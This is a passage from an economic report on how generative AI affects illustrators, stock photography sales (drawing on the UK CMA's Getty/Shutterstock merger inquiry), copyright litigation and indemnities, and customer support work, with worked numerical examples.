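Some of these buyers want to know who made the picture. Several artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey said their customers valued human work, and one thought the spread of AI pictures had brought in more such customers. Many conventions ban AI art. Publishers often forbid it too, partly because of copyright, which the lawsuits over training data have not settled. One illustrator said advertising clients were less strict.

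This evidence is biased because clients who are happy with AI pictures may stop hiring illustrators. The clients an illustrator still has will therefore tend to be the ones who reject AI. She could truthfully say that most of her clients forbid AI, even if most of her former clients now use it.

Technical limits also protected some work, but this protection can disappear. In 2022, comic artists benefited because image generators could not keep a character consistent. By March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could redraw an existing picture in a chosen style, so buyers no longer had to start from a written description each time.

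Skill alone has not reliably protected freelancers. Fabian Stephany, an Oxford researcher, argued in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026) that freelancers who sell standard services are losing out, while those with complex expertise are adapting. But Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that the best-rated freelancers on Upwork lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation. Both can be right if the complexity of the job matters more than the reputation of the person doing it. A highly rated logo designer charges extra for reliable quality, which is harder to justify when cheaper designers can produce similar work with AI.

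### Salaried artists

Evidence from freelance platforms is probably a poor guide to how soon artists with permanent jobs will lose them. A salaried designer also attends meetings, revises work for colleagues and looks after a brand's appearance. Her employer pays one salary for all of this, so it can't stop paying for individual pictures as a freelancer's client can.

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), by the economist Christos Makridis, compares American artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. Its data for 2017 to 2024 come from payroll statistics and household surveys, which also cover the self-employed. Makridis's summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International reports no clear fall in earnings in the more exposed occupations. The results for employment were mixed, and working hours changed more than pay.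 Artists mostly used AI for early ideas, drafts and learning.

However, Makridis measured exposure to language models, not image generators. An occupation that involves a lot of writing can score higher than one that is mostly drawing, even though image generators threaten the drawing occupation more. If illustrators were classed among the less exposed artists, the comparison could hide their losses. His results are good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay before 2025, but weak evidence about illustrators.

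Some salaried artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues felt they had to use AI, and at least one said her company had fired her. Artists whose superiors encouraged AI use tended to have formal jobs, while those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers.

Employers can also cut freelance work before they cut staff. Suppose a publisher has four staff designers and buys one more designer's worth of work from freelancers. If AI lets the staff produce 25% more, the publisher can stop buying freelance work and keep all four designers. Its payroll would show no effect of AI, even though the publisher would be paying for a fifth less design labor.

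## Stock images: buyers who use AI and still pay for photographs

Photographers who sell through a stock library earn a royalty each time somebody licenses one of their pictures. A picture of two nurses talking in a corridor can sell hundreds of times, to buyers such as hospitals, textbook publishers and bloggers. Image generators have been able to make simple pictures like this since 2022, when illustrators began to lose commissions. Stock libraries have lost sales too, but many of their customers now use AI and still pay for photographs.

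Much of the evidence comes from a UK merger inquiry. In January 2025 Getty Images agreed to buy its rival Shutterstock. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to work out where customers could go if the combined company raised its prices, which meant judging whether AI was a real alternative to a stock library. It could demand internal documents from both companies and their rivals. It published its findings in *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), but removed many of the figures because they were commercially sensitive.

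### How people buy stock pictures

Three companies dominate the market. The CMA estimated that Shutterstock had 30% to 40% of worldwide revenue from paid stock content in the first nine months of 2025, while Getty and Adobe Stock had 20% to 30% each. No other supplier had more than 5%. These shares exclude AI generators and most of the stock content that people use through the design platform Canva.

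Some customers buy single pictures or packs of credits. Others subscribe to download a fixed or unlimited number of pictures, and some get pictures as part of their design software. Subscriptions are most common among larger customers. Small businesses and freelancers, who mostly use Shutterstock's website or iStock (Getty's cheaper brand), more often pay in other ways.

In the customer survey that the CMA commissioned, 77% of respondents used more than one supplier, usually because they wanted a wider choice of pictures. Only 9% said price was their main reason for choosing a supplier, so a cheaper source of pictures attracts these customers less than one might expect.

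### When switching is worth it

A buyer gains from switching to AI if

saving per picture × number of pictures > cost of switching

The saving per picture is the price of a stock picture minus the cost of an AI picture, which includes the time staff spend writing prompts and rejecting bad results. The cost of switching includes choosing a tool, agreeing on rules for its use and training people. The table applies the rule to three invented buyers who would each save $5 a picture.

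| Buyer | Pictures a year | Saving in a year | Cost of switching | Worth it within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance web designer | 20 | $100 | $50 | Yes |
| Marketing firm | 200 | $1,000 | $1,500 | No |
| Large publisher | 5,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 | No |

The freelancer saves the least but switches first, because she doesn't need anyone's permission. If a better generator raised the saving to $8 a picture, the marketing firm would save $1,600 a year and the publisher $40,000, so both would switch in the same year. They might also switch for a saving of $5 a picture if they expected to use the tool for two years. But a buyer who expects a much better tool next year has a reason to wait, to avoid paying to switch twice.

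Design software can make switching to AI easier. The CMA found that 55% of customers had used their latest stock picture with Adobe's design tools, and Adobe offers an image generator called Firefly. A designer who already pays for Adobe's software doesn't have to find a new supplier to try AI.

Once a customer has paid for a year's subscription, another download costs nothing, so using an AI picture instead saves no money until the subscription ends. Even then, cancelling may not save money unless AI replaces most of the customer's photographs. Suppose a magazine pays $1,200 a year for 300 pictures, and single pictures cost $12 each. If AI replaces 100 of them, buying the other 200 individually would cost $2,400, so the magazine keeps its subscription. Cancelling saves money only if AI replaces more than 200. A smaller subscription would let the magazine save something sooner.

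Renewal dates alone can delay a switch to AI by six months on average. Suppose a generator becomes good enough for every annual subscriber on 1 January, and renewal dates are spread evenly over the year. Subscribers would have to wait between zero and twelve months for their subscriptions to end, or six months on average. The library would still earn half its usual revenue from them that year, even if they all decided to leave on the first day.

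If annual subscribers first spend three months testing the generator, their average delay rises to nine months. Monthly subscribers wait only about two weeks on average, and people who buy single pictures can stop at once. Without the testing period, if annual plans brought in half of a library's sales, and monthly plans and single purchases a quarter each, the average delay would be just over three months. Renewals can therefore hide the first months of a decline, but they can't explain why so many customers were still buying photographs more than three years after image generators arrived.

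### What the customers said

For the survey in *Getty/Shutterstock Merger* (2026), DJS Research emailed 11,200 people in the UK who had recently bought or downloaded content from Getty or Shutterstock, and offered them a £25 voucher to take part. Between 16 December 2025 and 23 January 2026, 496 people completed the questionnaire, 4% of them by telephone. The response rate was between 5.2% and 6.5% in each of four customer groups.

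| Answer | Share of the 496 customers |
|---|---|
| Had made or altered images or videos with AI in the past year | 63% |
| Had made new ones | 52% |
| Had altered existing ones | 44% |
| Would have bought from another paid supplier if theirs had been unavailable | 72% |
| Would have used AI instead | 2% |
| Expected to use AI more over the next two years | 60% |

Respondents said what they would have done if the supplier of their most recent purchase had been unavailable. Only about ten of the 496 would have made the picture or video with AI, and the share was 1% to 3% in each of the four groups. Most would have gone to a competitor. Among Getty's customers, 39% would have bought from Shutterstock, and 44% of Shutterstock's customers would have bought from Getty. About 13% of all respondents would have looked for free content.

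Of the 258 people who had made pictures or videos with AI, 160 (62%) rated them as worse than stock content and 25 rated them as better. The most common complaint by far was a lack of realism, followed by low resolution and results that did not fit what the customer needed. People were less critical of existing pictures they had altered with AI, but about half still considered them worse than unaltered stock pictures.

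Customers most often bought stock pictures for advertising and made AI pictures for internal presentations or social media. A slightly unreal face matters less on a slide for colleagues than on an advertising poster. Only 18% of those who made AI pictures did so at least once a week, and 31% did so less than once every three months.

Sixty percent of customers expected to use AI more, 36% slightly and 24% considerably. Of those, 72% said they expected AI's quality to improve, the most common reason. About one customer in six did not plan to use AI at all. People who held back often mentioned legal and licensing worries, as well as quality and authenticity.

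As with the surveys of illustrators, the low response rate may have skewed the results. The sample also included only people who had used Getty or Shutterstock in the previous six months, or twelve for customers of Shutterstock's website, so it left out people who had already given up stock libraries for AI. The 2% figure is good evidence about the customers who remained at the end of 2025, but not about those who had left.

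### Signs that AI had already replaced some purchases

The CMA found evidence of a larger effect in documents and statements from three competitors of Getty and Shutterstock, and concluded that AI may already have replaced about 10% of stock content.

The three pieces of evidence measured different things. Two came from competitors' internal documents on the use of traditional stock pictures. The third came from a library where AI-generated items made up 9% to 10% of downloads between 2024 and 2025. Those downloads replaced photographs, but the library still made the sale, whereas a company that makes its own pictures with a chatbot doesn't pay a library. The 10% is therefore a rough estimate, and adding up the separate losses could give a higher or lower figure.

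Revenue and downloads from stock content had also been falling at both merging companies since at least 2023, more steeply at Shutterstock. Half of the large customers that the CMA interviewed had cut their spending in recent years. One had cut its spending with the two companies by nearly 50% in three years. Large advertising agencies partly blamed AI for their lower spending.

Some of those lost sales probably went to other libraries. Adobe's stock business had grown relative to both companies, and Canva was expanding quickly. When a customer moves from Shutterstock to Adobe Stock, Shutterstock loses revenue but photographers as a group may not.

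In documents that the CMA partly redacted, Getty and Shutterstock named AI as one of several causes of their decline. They had an incentive to emphasise AI, because a regulator is more likely to approve a merger if the companies face strong competition from elsewhere. The CMA generally gives more weight to documents that companies wrote before they planned a merger. Here it also considered recent ones, because AI was changing quickly, and relied on them where other evidence agreed. It accepted that AI had contributed to the decline but found that the two businesses were not shrinking as fast as the companies had argued.

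### Why both results can be true

The figure of 2% of customers who would have turned to AI covers only pictures that customers still bought, so it leaves out the 10% of stock use that AI may already have replaced. Suppose a charity used to buy 100 stock pictures a year. It now makes ten of them with AI, mostly for internal slides, and buys the other 90. If a researcher asks what it would have done instead of its latest purchase, it will answer about one of those 90, which it had already decided not to make with AI. It will say that it would have gone to another library, even though AI has replaced 10% of its purchases.

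The question also asked customers for their next choice, and another library is usually the closest match to the one they already use. A customer might think AI is good enough and still prefer to buy a similar photograph from another library. If all the libraries had raised their prices together, more customers might have chosen AI.

Of the surveyed customers who had made AI pictures, 46% had used them in place of stock content, which is about 24% of all customers surveyed (0.46 × 0.52). Depending on the customer group, between one in ten and three in ten of the AI users had made pictures for purposes they would not previously have used stock content for, so those pictures did not replace stock sales.

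These answers are hard to reconcile with a 10% loss among current customers alone. If all customers bought equal amounts, the 24% would have had to replace about 42% (0.10 ÷ 0.24) of their purchases with AI to reduce the total by 10%. That seems too much for people who mostly used AI less than once a week. Some of the loss may have come from customers who left, or from a few large buyers who used AI heavily. The competitors' figures also included customers outside Britain.

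Altering pictures with AI can also reduce sales. One large customer told the CMA that it used AI to adapt pictures it had already licensed, so it could use each one several times. For example, an advertiser that once licensed separate pictures of a kitchen for its spring and Christmas campaigns can now license one and add the decorations. It would still correctly report using stock photographs, even though it bought half as many.

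### How the regulator changed its mind

The CMA investigated the merger in two stages and reached different conclusions about AI in each. In October 2025, at the end of the first stage, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2025) stated that the CMA had not seen evidence that AI was an alternative for a significant proportion of demand, or was likely to become one in the next few years. It mentioned customers' concerns about authenticity, quality and licensing. It also suggested that Getty and Shutterstock might be well placed to sell their own AI tools, since they had large licensed libraries for training models.

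The CMA concluded in its final report of May 2026 that AI was already putting "at least a moderate constraint" on Getty and Shutterstock, and that this pressure was likely to grow substantially within a few years. It no longer expected the two companies to benefit much from their libraries. Among customers who had made AI pictures, 24% of Shutterstock's had used its AI tools, while almost none of Getty's had used the tools Getty offered. Large customers used neither company's tools, and one that had tested them found them worse than others.

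According to the press release *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026), the CMA changed its conclusion because AI had continued to develop during the investigation and the CMA had collected more evidence. An AI company had described significant improvements in its image tools within three to six months. One large customer had increased its use of AI slowly in 2024, then saw a "significant increase in demand" from its own staff and clients during 2025.

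The two stages also use different legal tests. The CMA first asks whether there is a realistic prospect that a merger will substantially reduce competition, and then whether that is more likely than not. If the CMA had put the chance of such harm at 30% throughout, it could have objected at the first stage and approved the merger at the second without learning anything new about AI. But its statements about AI's likely progress also changed, so the different test can explain only part of the reversal.

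Few customers were ready to replace their supplier with AI at the time of the survey, so the CMA's final decision gave a lot of weight to what customers and competitors expected. People are often wrong about how they will use a new technology, so the spending of large customers was better evidence. Most of the advertising agencies the CMA interviewed were already investing in AI, including their own systems for making content.

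The CMA also expected strong competition from Adobe and, to a lesser extent, Canva, so its approval doesn't imply that AI alone could have kept prices down. The US Department of Justice had approved the merger without conditions on 23 February 2026, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes.

In the UK, the remaining problem was editorial content, meaning pictures of news, sport and celebrities. An AI picture of a football match is no use to a newspaper that needs to show what happened. Getty was already by far the largest supplier to the British media, so the CMA required Shutterstock to sell its whole editorial business before the merger could proceed. The companies had offered this at the end of the first stage, but later proposed to sell only two celebrity picture agencies.

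Getty ended the agreement in July 2026, when the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business was at an advanced stage. The CMA called the decision "ultimately a commercial choice" and did not give Getty's reasons. The companies had expected to save $150 million to $200 million a year, and the CMA pointed out that most of this would have come from their stock businesses, which Getty could still have combined. Objections to combining the stock businesses therefore can't have been the reason. But Getty was short of cash by then, and Shutterstock's stock sales were falling.

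### Revenue, training data and a bankruptcy

Total revenue makes both companies look healthier than they are, because it rose in 2025 while their stock content sales fell. Based on the CMA's figures, Getty's revenue was about $980 million that year and Shutterstock's about $990 million, each roughly 5% higher than in 2024. (The CMA also gives pound figures that imply a fall at Shutterstock, but its 2024 figure of £817 million doesn't match the $935 million in the company's annual report.)

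Other income made up the difference. Getty also sells editorial pictures, for which AI is a poor substitute. Shutterstock bought Envato, which sells subscriptions to pictures and design templates, in 2024, so 2025 was the first year to include twelve months of Envato's revenue. Both companies also license their libraries to AI developers for training image generators. The CMA withheld the amounts but called this licensing a material source of revenue for both companies, though small compared with Getty's total. The evidence on whether it would last was mixed.

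A stock library can earn money from AI even as AI reduces its photograph sales. If those sales fall by $10 million and its sales of training data rise by $10 million, its revenue stays the same. Photographers' losses depend on how much of the training income the library passes on to them.

StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026) reports that Getty's revenue fell 2.5% from a year earlier, to $229.1 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Sales were weak at iStock and among advertising agencies, but Getty's business with large companies grew.

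This is roughly what the switching rule would predict. Many iStock customers are sole traders, who can change tools without anyone's approval and often have no subscription that has to run out first. Large companies need more approvals, and more of them subscribe. The result doesn't prove that switching costs are the cause, because large companies also buy more of the premium and editorial pictures that AI has trouble replacing. Agencies are the main exception, since they are large but buy enough pictures to make even an expensive switch worthwhile.

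A stock library can also lose customers to AI before they see its pictures. According to StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026), Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, said generative AI was affecting how the company gained customers through online search. Someone who asks a chatbot for a picture may never reach the search results where iStock would have appeared, and a survey of existing customers would not include that person.

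On 21 October 2026 Getty filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. The reorganisation plan would cancel all 421 million existing shares and give control to the Getty family and Koch, according to Rijo's *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt* (2026). The family and Koch had committed to invest up to $533 million, according to Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026). A court hearing on 14 December will decide whether the plan goes ahead.

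Getty's bankruptcy is weak evidence of how much work AI has replaced. The company had about $1.19 billion of net debt at the end of 2024, more than a year's revenue. According to *ストックフォト最大手、Getty Imagesが米連邦破産法11条の適用申請へ 非上場化で再建目指す* (久遠, 2026), the abandoned merger cost Getty over $100 million, and AI and changes in online search also contributed to the bankruptcy by reducing demand for stock photographs. In the second quarter Getty still made an operating profit of about 14% of its revenue. A company with little debt could have survived a 2.5% fall in sales, but weaker stock sales made Getty's debt harder to service.

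### What happens to the photographers

Photographers can lose sales even if stock libraries keep their customers, because a customer who licenses an AI picture from a library still counts as a stock customer. Getty and Shutterstock together have more than 1.5 million contributors, but the CMA's evidence covers what customers buy, not what contributors earn.

Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied this kind of competition in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), using data from an online marketplace that allowed the sale of AI-generated images. The total number of images rose sharply, but the number of human-made ones fell. Buyers had a wider choice and bought AI images too, so people who made pictures without AI faced more competition for sales. The number of human-made images may have fallen because photographers gave up, or because some of them began to upload AI pictures instead.

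AI pictures make up a much smaller share of a library's sales than of its items. In the competing library where AI items accounted for 9% to 10% of downloads, they made up about 70% of the items on offer, so the average item made without AI was downloaded more than twenty times as often as the average AI item. AI pictures cost so little to make that people can upload thousands that nobody buys.

But even a small loss of sales can stop photographers from taking new pictures. Suppose a photographer spends $100 on models and travel for a shoot and expects the pictures to earn $105 in royalties over the following years. If AI takes 10% of her sales, she can expect only $94.50, so she cancels the shoot. Her new work stops, but her income falls by only a tenth because her older pictures are still selling from the library.

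The library's customers would not notice either, since they could still choose from millions of existing photographs. Her income would fall further as her pictures aged and customers stopped choosing those that showed old computers and phones.

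## Copyright and licensing uncertainty as a reason to wait

A stock library can license a photograph to a customer because it has an agreement with the photographer, but a customer who generates a picture with AI faces three legal risks. The developer may have broken copyright law by training its model on other people's work, and a court could make the developer withdraw the product. The picture may copy a protected work, such as a cartoon character, and the owner could sue whoever publishes it. The customer may also have no copyright in the picture, so a competitor could reuse it without paying.

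### Training on other people's work

To train an image generator, a developer copies millions of pictures, often without asking the owners. In the United States, whether this is legal depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

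Trial judges have given different answers on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, mostly in cases about text. Contreras (2026) summarised three of them in July. One judge rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, a start-up that trained its legal research tool on Thomson Reuters material. Another found that Anthropic could train language models on books, but not build a general library from pirated copies. In a case against Meta, the judge thought that training on books without permission would usually be unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not developed their evidence.

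A federal appeals court upheld the Ross decision on 29 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, however, that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Anthropic settled with the authors who sued it in August 2025 for at least $1.5 billion. The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025) shows it paying in instalments until September 2027. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review the judge's view of training in that case.

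In October 2026, the two sides in New York were still arguing over whether OpenAI's training was fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argued in a brief that developers now buy licences for training data, so training without one deprives owners of sales. Getty's and Shutterstock's income from such licences supports this. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), which has represented OpenAI, saw judges beginning to agree that training a general-purpose model puts the works to a very different use, which favours developers. But it saw sharp disagreement on other points and did not expect the question to be settled in 2026.

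The American suits against image generators are even further from being decided. Artists began the first class action in January 2023, and the defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The judge has twice postponed the hearing at which he could decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). It is now scheduled for 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the suit began, and there is no trial date.

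Getty is suing Stability AI in California over more than 12 million photographs, and in April 2026 a judge allowed most of its claims to go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal*, 2026). EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 of them. The companies argue that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late and that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026).

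Getty's British case against Stability AI did not settle whether training an AI model on copyrighted pictures is legal. Getty dropped its training claim because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids companies to import or deal in if they have reason to know it is one. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this claim because the model does not store the pictures it learned from. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, which applied to old versions of Stable Diffusion, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

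The judge allowed Getty to appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy" because the answer could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the trade mark finding, according to Mondaq. Getty's case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The appeal cannot decide whether training in Britain would be lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim. Unless Getty wins, developers who train their models abroad face little legal threat in Britain, according to *Sidley Discusses the UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (Gringras and Righini, 2025).

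In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. Courts are still working out how far this covers generative AI. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* reports that a week after the British ruling, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce, and the court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the law lecturer Alina Trapova says that technical differences between AI systems can lead courts to different results.

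### Pictures that copy a protected work

Even a lawfully trained image generator can produce a picture that is too similar to someone else's. The copyright owner may then sue the picture's publisher as well as the developer, and the publisher can be liable even if it didn't know the picture was a copy.

Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney in California. Midjourney has tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limits internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the decision does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If the court accepts Midjourney's argument, copyright owners may have more reason to pursue its customers.

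European decisions have so far focused on developers. The High Court held Stability AI responsible for the Getty watermarks on some generated pictures. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, and neither case rules out liability for a customer who publishes an infringing picture.

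Buyers can themselves reduce the risk that a generated picture infringes copyright. An editor runs little risk if she asks for a tired nurse in a corridor and then searches the web for similar pictures, but a lot if she asks for a famous cartoon mouse. She would need to check her pictures even if courts ruled all training lawful, so she gains little by waiting for a decision.

### Who owns the picture

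The US Copyright Office does not register works made purely by AI. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a challenge to that position. The refusal leaves the rule in place but does not endorse it. A person who edits or arranges AI material can still claim copyright in their own contribution.

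British law, as written, is more generous. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, when a computer generates a work without a human author, the copyright belongs to whoever made the arrangements for creating it. Courts have hardly tested this rule, and the government has consulted on abolishing it. In the EU, copyright protects an author's own intellectual creation, which in practice requires human creative choices.

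How much it matters to own a picture depends on its use. A company that wants a mascot needs to stop others from copying it, which is a good reason to hire an illustrator. Customers of stock libraries usually don't own the photographs they license, and their competitors can often license the same ones. The ownership rules therefore protect commissioned illustration from AI more than they protect stock photography.

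### When waiting is worth more than adopting

The training question is the one a buyer might sensibly wait for a court to answer. Suppose AI pictures would save a marketing agency $100,000 a year for five years, but there is a 30% chance that a court rules against the developer at the end of the first year. The agency would then have to stop using the tool and spend $400,000 replacing published pictures and settling claims.

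If the agency adopts now, it has a 70% chance of saving $500,000. It also has a 30% chance of saving $100,000 and then losing $400,000, a net loss of $300,000. On average it gains $260,000 (0.7 × $500,000 − 0.3 × $300,000).

If the company waits a year, it will know the ruling before it decides. It then has a 70% chance of saving $400,000 over the remaining four years and a 30% chance of never adopting, which costs nothing. On average it gains 0.7 × $400,000, or $280,000.

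| | No adverse ruling (70%) | Adverse ruling (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | $500,000 | −$300,000 | $260,000 |
| Wait a year | $400,000 | $0 | $280,000 |
| Adopt now, with the supplier covering the loss | $500,000 | $100,000 | $380,000 |

Adopting now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth $20,000 more. By waiting, the agency gives up a certain first-year saving of $100,000 but avoids a 30% chance of a ruling that would cost it $400,000, an average loss of $120,000. It should wait whenever the probability of the ruling times the loss is greater than the first year's saving, which here means any probability above 25%.

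The example assumes a ruling after one year, but the artists' case will take far longer. If the ruling came after three years, adopting now would be worth $320,000 on average and waiting only $140,000, because an agency that waited would miss three years of savings. But the possible loss might also grow with each year of published pictures. If it grew by $400,000 a year, adopting now would be worth only $80,000, and waiting would again be better. A long legal delay therefore favours early adoption only if the possible loss does not grow too quickly.

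The example also assumes that a ruling against the developer hurts its customers, but Claude stayed on the market after Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. If only one adverse ruling in three forced customers to stop and pay, the agency's risk would be 10% instead of 30%. Adopting now would then be worth $420,000, and waiting would be worth $360,000.

A real agency can also adopt AI for some pictures and not others. Replacing a picture on an internal slide would cost little, so the agency could generate those pictures now and keep licensing photographs for advertising. Similarly, a few large customers told the CMA that they tended to use AI where authenticity or legal risk mattered less.

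The example leaves out the chance that the ruling will settle very little. A developer could win in California and lose in Munich, and either ruling could be appealed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 American copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August. A buyer who wanted all of them resolved might wait the whole five years.

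### What an indemnity changes

An indemnity is a supplier's promise to cover the customer's legal costs if the supplied content infringes someone's rights. If it covers the whole $400,000, the agency still loses the tool after an adverse ruling but keeps the first year's saving. Adopting now is then worth 0.7 × $500,000 + 0.3 × $100,000, or $380,000, and the agency no longer has a reason to wait. Adopting now becomes as good as waiting once the supplier covers about $67,000, a sixth of the possible loss.

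In 2023 the large suppliers began promising to protect business customers against copyright claims. Adobe offered businesses an indemnity for pictures from its Firefly generator, which it said it had trained on licensed and out-of-copyright material. Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot tools, as long as the customers had used the built-in content filters. Google made business customers separate promises covering its training data and the output, but excluded customers who set out to infringe. OpenAI's Copyright Shield covered ChatGPT Enterprise and companies that built on its developer platform, but not people with free or personal accounts.

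Getty and Shutterstock told the CMA that most AI suppliers now offered comprehensive indemnities, so legal protection was no longer a barrier to adopting AI. This claim helped their case for merging, but the indemnities have exclusions. A sole trader with a personal account may have no cover. OpenAI's terms have also excluded some trade mark claims and output that the customer modified. A designer who edits an AI picture is therefore better able to claim copyright in the result but may lose the indemnity.

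Indemnities tend to cover legal claims, but not the cost of reprinting a brochure or the savings lost if the tool disappears. They are also worth no more than the supplier can pay. Google could survive a settlement as large as Anthropic's, but a small image company probably could not.

### Do legal worries really delay buyers?

DJS Research surveyed British customers of Getty and Shutterstock. Among the 183 who had neither made nor altered pictures with AI, 46% named legal and licensing concerns as a barrier to using it. Among the 313 who had, 43% named the same concerns as a barrier to using it more.

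If legal worries stopped people from starting, they should be much more common among non-users than users. The gap was three percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The groups differed more on consent, with 49% of non-users and 34% of users uncomfortable with models that may have trained on pictures without the owners' permission. Some of that discomfort is moral, and a ruling that such training was legal would not necessarily remove it.

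The similar figures for users and non-users don't rule out an effect, however. Someone who makes AI pictures for slides may still avoid them in advertisements for legal reasons. The survey would count her as a user, but her worry would still protect sales of stock photographs.

DJS Research also asked all 496 customers how relevant it was to their decision that an AI model had been trained on images obtained with consent. Two-thirds called it fairly or very relevant. But among customers who had generated pictures, only 24% of Shutterstock's and almost none of Getty's had used their supplier's own generator, which was built on a licensed library. Counting people who had only altered pictures as well, six of 147 Getty customers had used Getty's generator. The most popular tools came from Adobe, OpenAI, Google and Midjourney.

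The low use of Getty's and Shutterstock's image generators is only limited evidence that legal worries don't deter customers. Customers who cared about consent could instead choose Firefly, which Adobe also advertises as safe for commercial use and which many of them already had in their design software. Getty's and Shutterstock's tools may also have been worse. But the popularity of OpenAI and Midjourney, both of which copyright owners are suing, suggests that many customers who care about consent don't choose their tools on that basis.

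Customers' reasons for choosing a stock library support the same conclusion. Among those with a free choice of supplier, only 6% to 13% in each customer group gave service as their main reason, a category that included proper licensing and indemnity as well as easy downloads and good search. But people rarely choose a supplier for something that all its rivals also offer, so a customer could take a library's legal protection for granted and miss it only after switching to AI.

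The evidence that legal risk delays buying is stronger for large companies. Several that the CMA interviewed had not begun to replace stock pictures with AI, and they mentioned in particular the legal risk of models trained on unlicensed content. Among non-users of AI, customers of Getty Images and of Shutterstock's business service were also more likely than others to name company policy as a barrier. Large companies have legal departments that can forbid a tool their designers want. Legal uncertainty therefore probably delays large companies' public use of AI pictures, while for many smaller buyers it is one objection among several and seldom decisive.

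Little evidence shows how buyers react to court decisions. DJS Research began its survey six weeks after the High Court ruled mostly in Stability AI's favour, and found that legal worries were still common. But no earlier survey asked the same questions, so they may have been more common before the ruling.

The large customer whose demand for AI jumped during 2025 told the CMA that there had been more "nervousness" about AI in 2023. It said that many of its bigger clients were becoming keener on AI, often because it was cheaper, and that the technology was changing quickly. Courts ruled both for and against AI developers in 2025.

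AI use by American firms in general also rose between late 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* puts the number of copyright suits at just over 70 at the end of 2025, and the August map shows 138. Legal uncertainty did not stop adoption, but most business uses of AI don't involve publishing pictures. Lawsuits also tend to follow use, so both could have risen even if legal worries held some buyers back.

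## Customer support: measured gains, uneven job losses

Companies don't publish their answers to customers' questions, so copyright is much less of a concern in customer support than in advertising. They also keep records of each conversation, which have let researchers measure AI's effects on support workers more precisely than in the other three markets. Researchers found large gains in data from as early as 2020 and 2021. Worldwide call centre employment began to fall about three years later, while the Philippines, one of the largest employers, kept adding jobs.

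### From the chatbot to the specialist

On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, a customer who wants a refund first talks to a chatbot. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chatbot looks up the order and suggests solutions from a fixed list. If none of them helps, a human agent takes over in the same chat window and can see past orders and search a library of standard replies. Many companies add a third stage, in which a specialist or manager takes the cases an agent can't settle, such as a disputed fraud claim.

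Generative AI can enter at any of these stages. It can replace the fixed list with a system that holds a conversation and issues the refund itself. It can also help a human agent by suggesting replies, finding the right document and summarising the call afterwards. Only the first use handles a whole query without a human agent.

The queries AI takes tend to be the easy ones, so those left over are longer and harder. In this invented support centre, agents handle 1,000 queries a day:

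| Type of query | Queries a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and order tracking | 600 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Billing errors and returns | 300 | 12 | 3,600 |
| Disputes and complaints | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |

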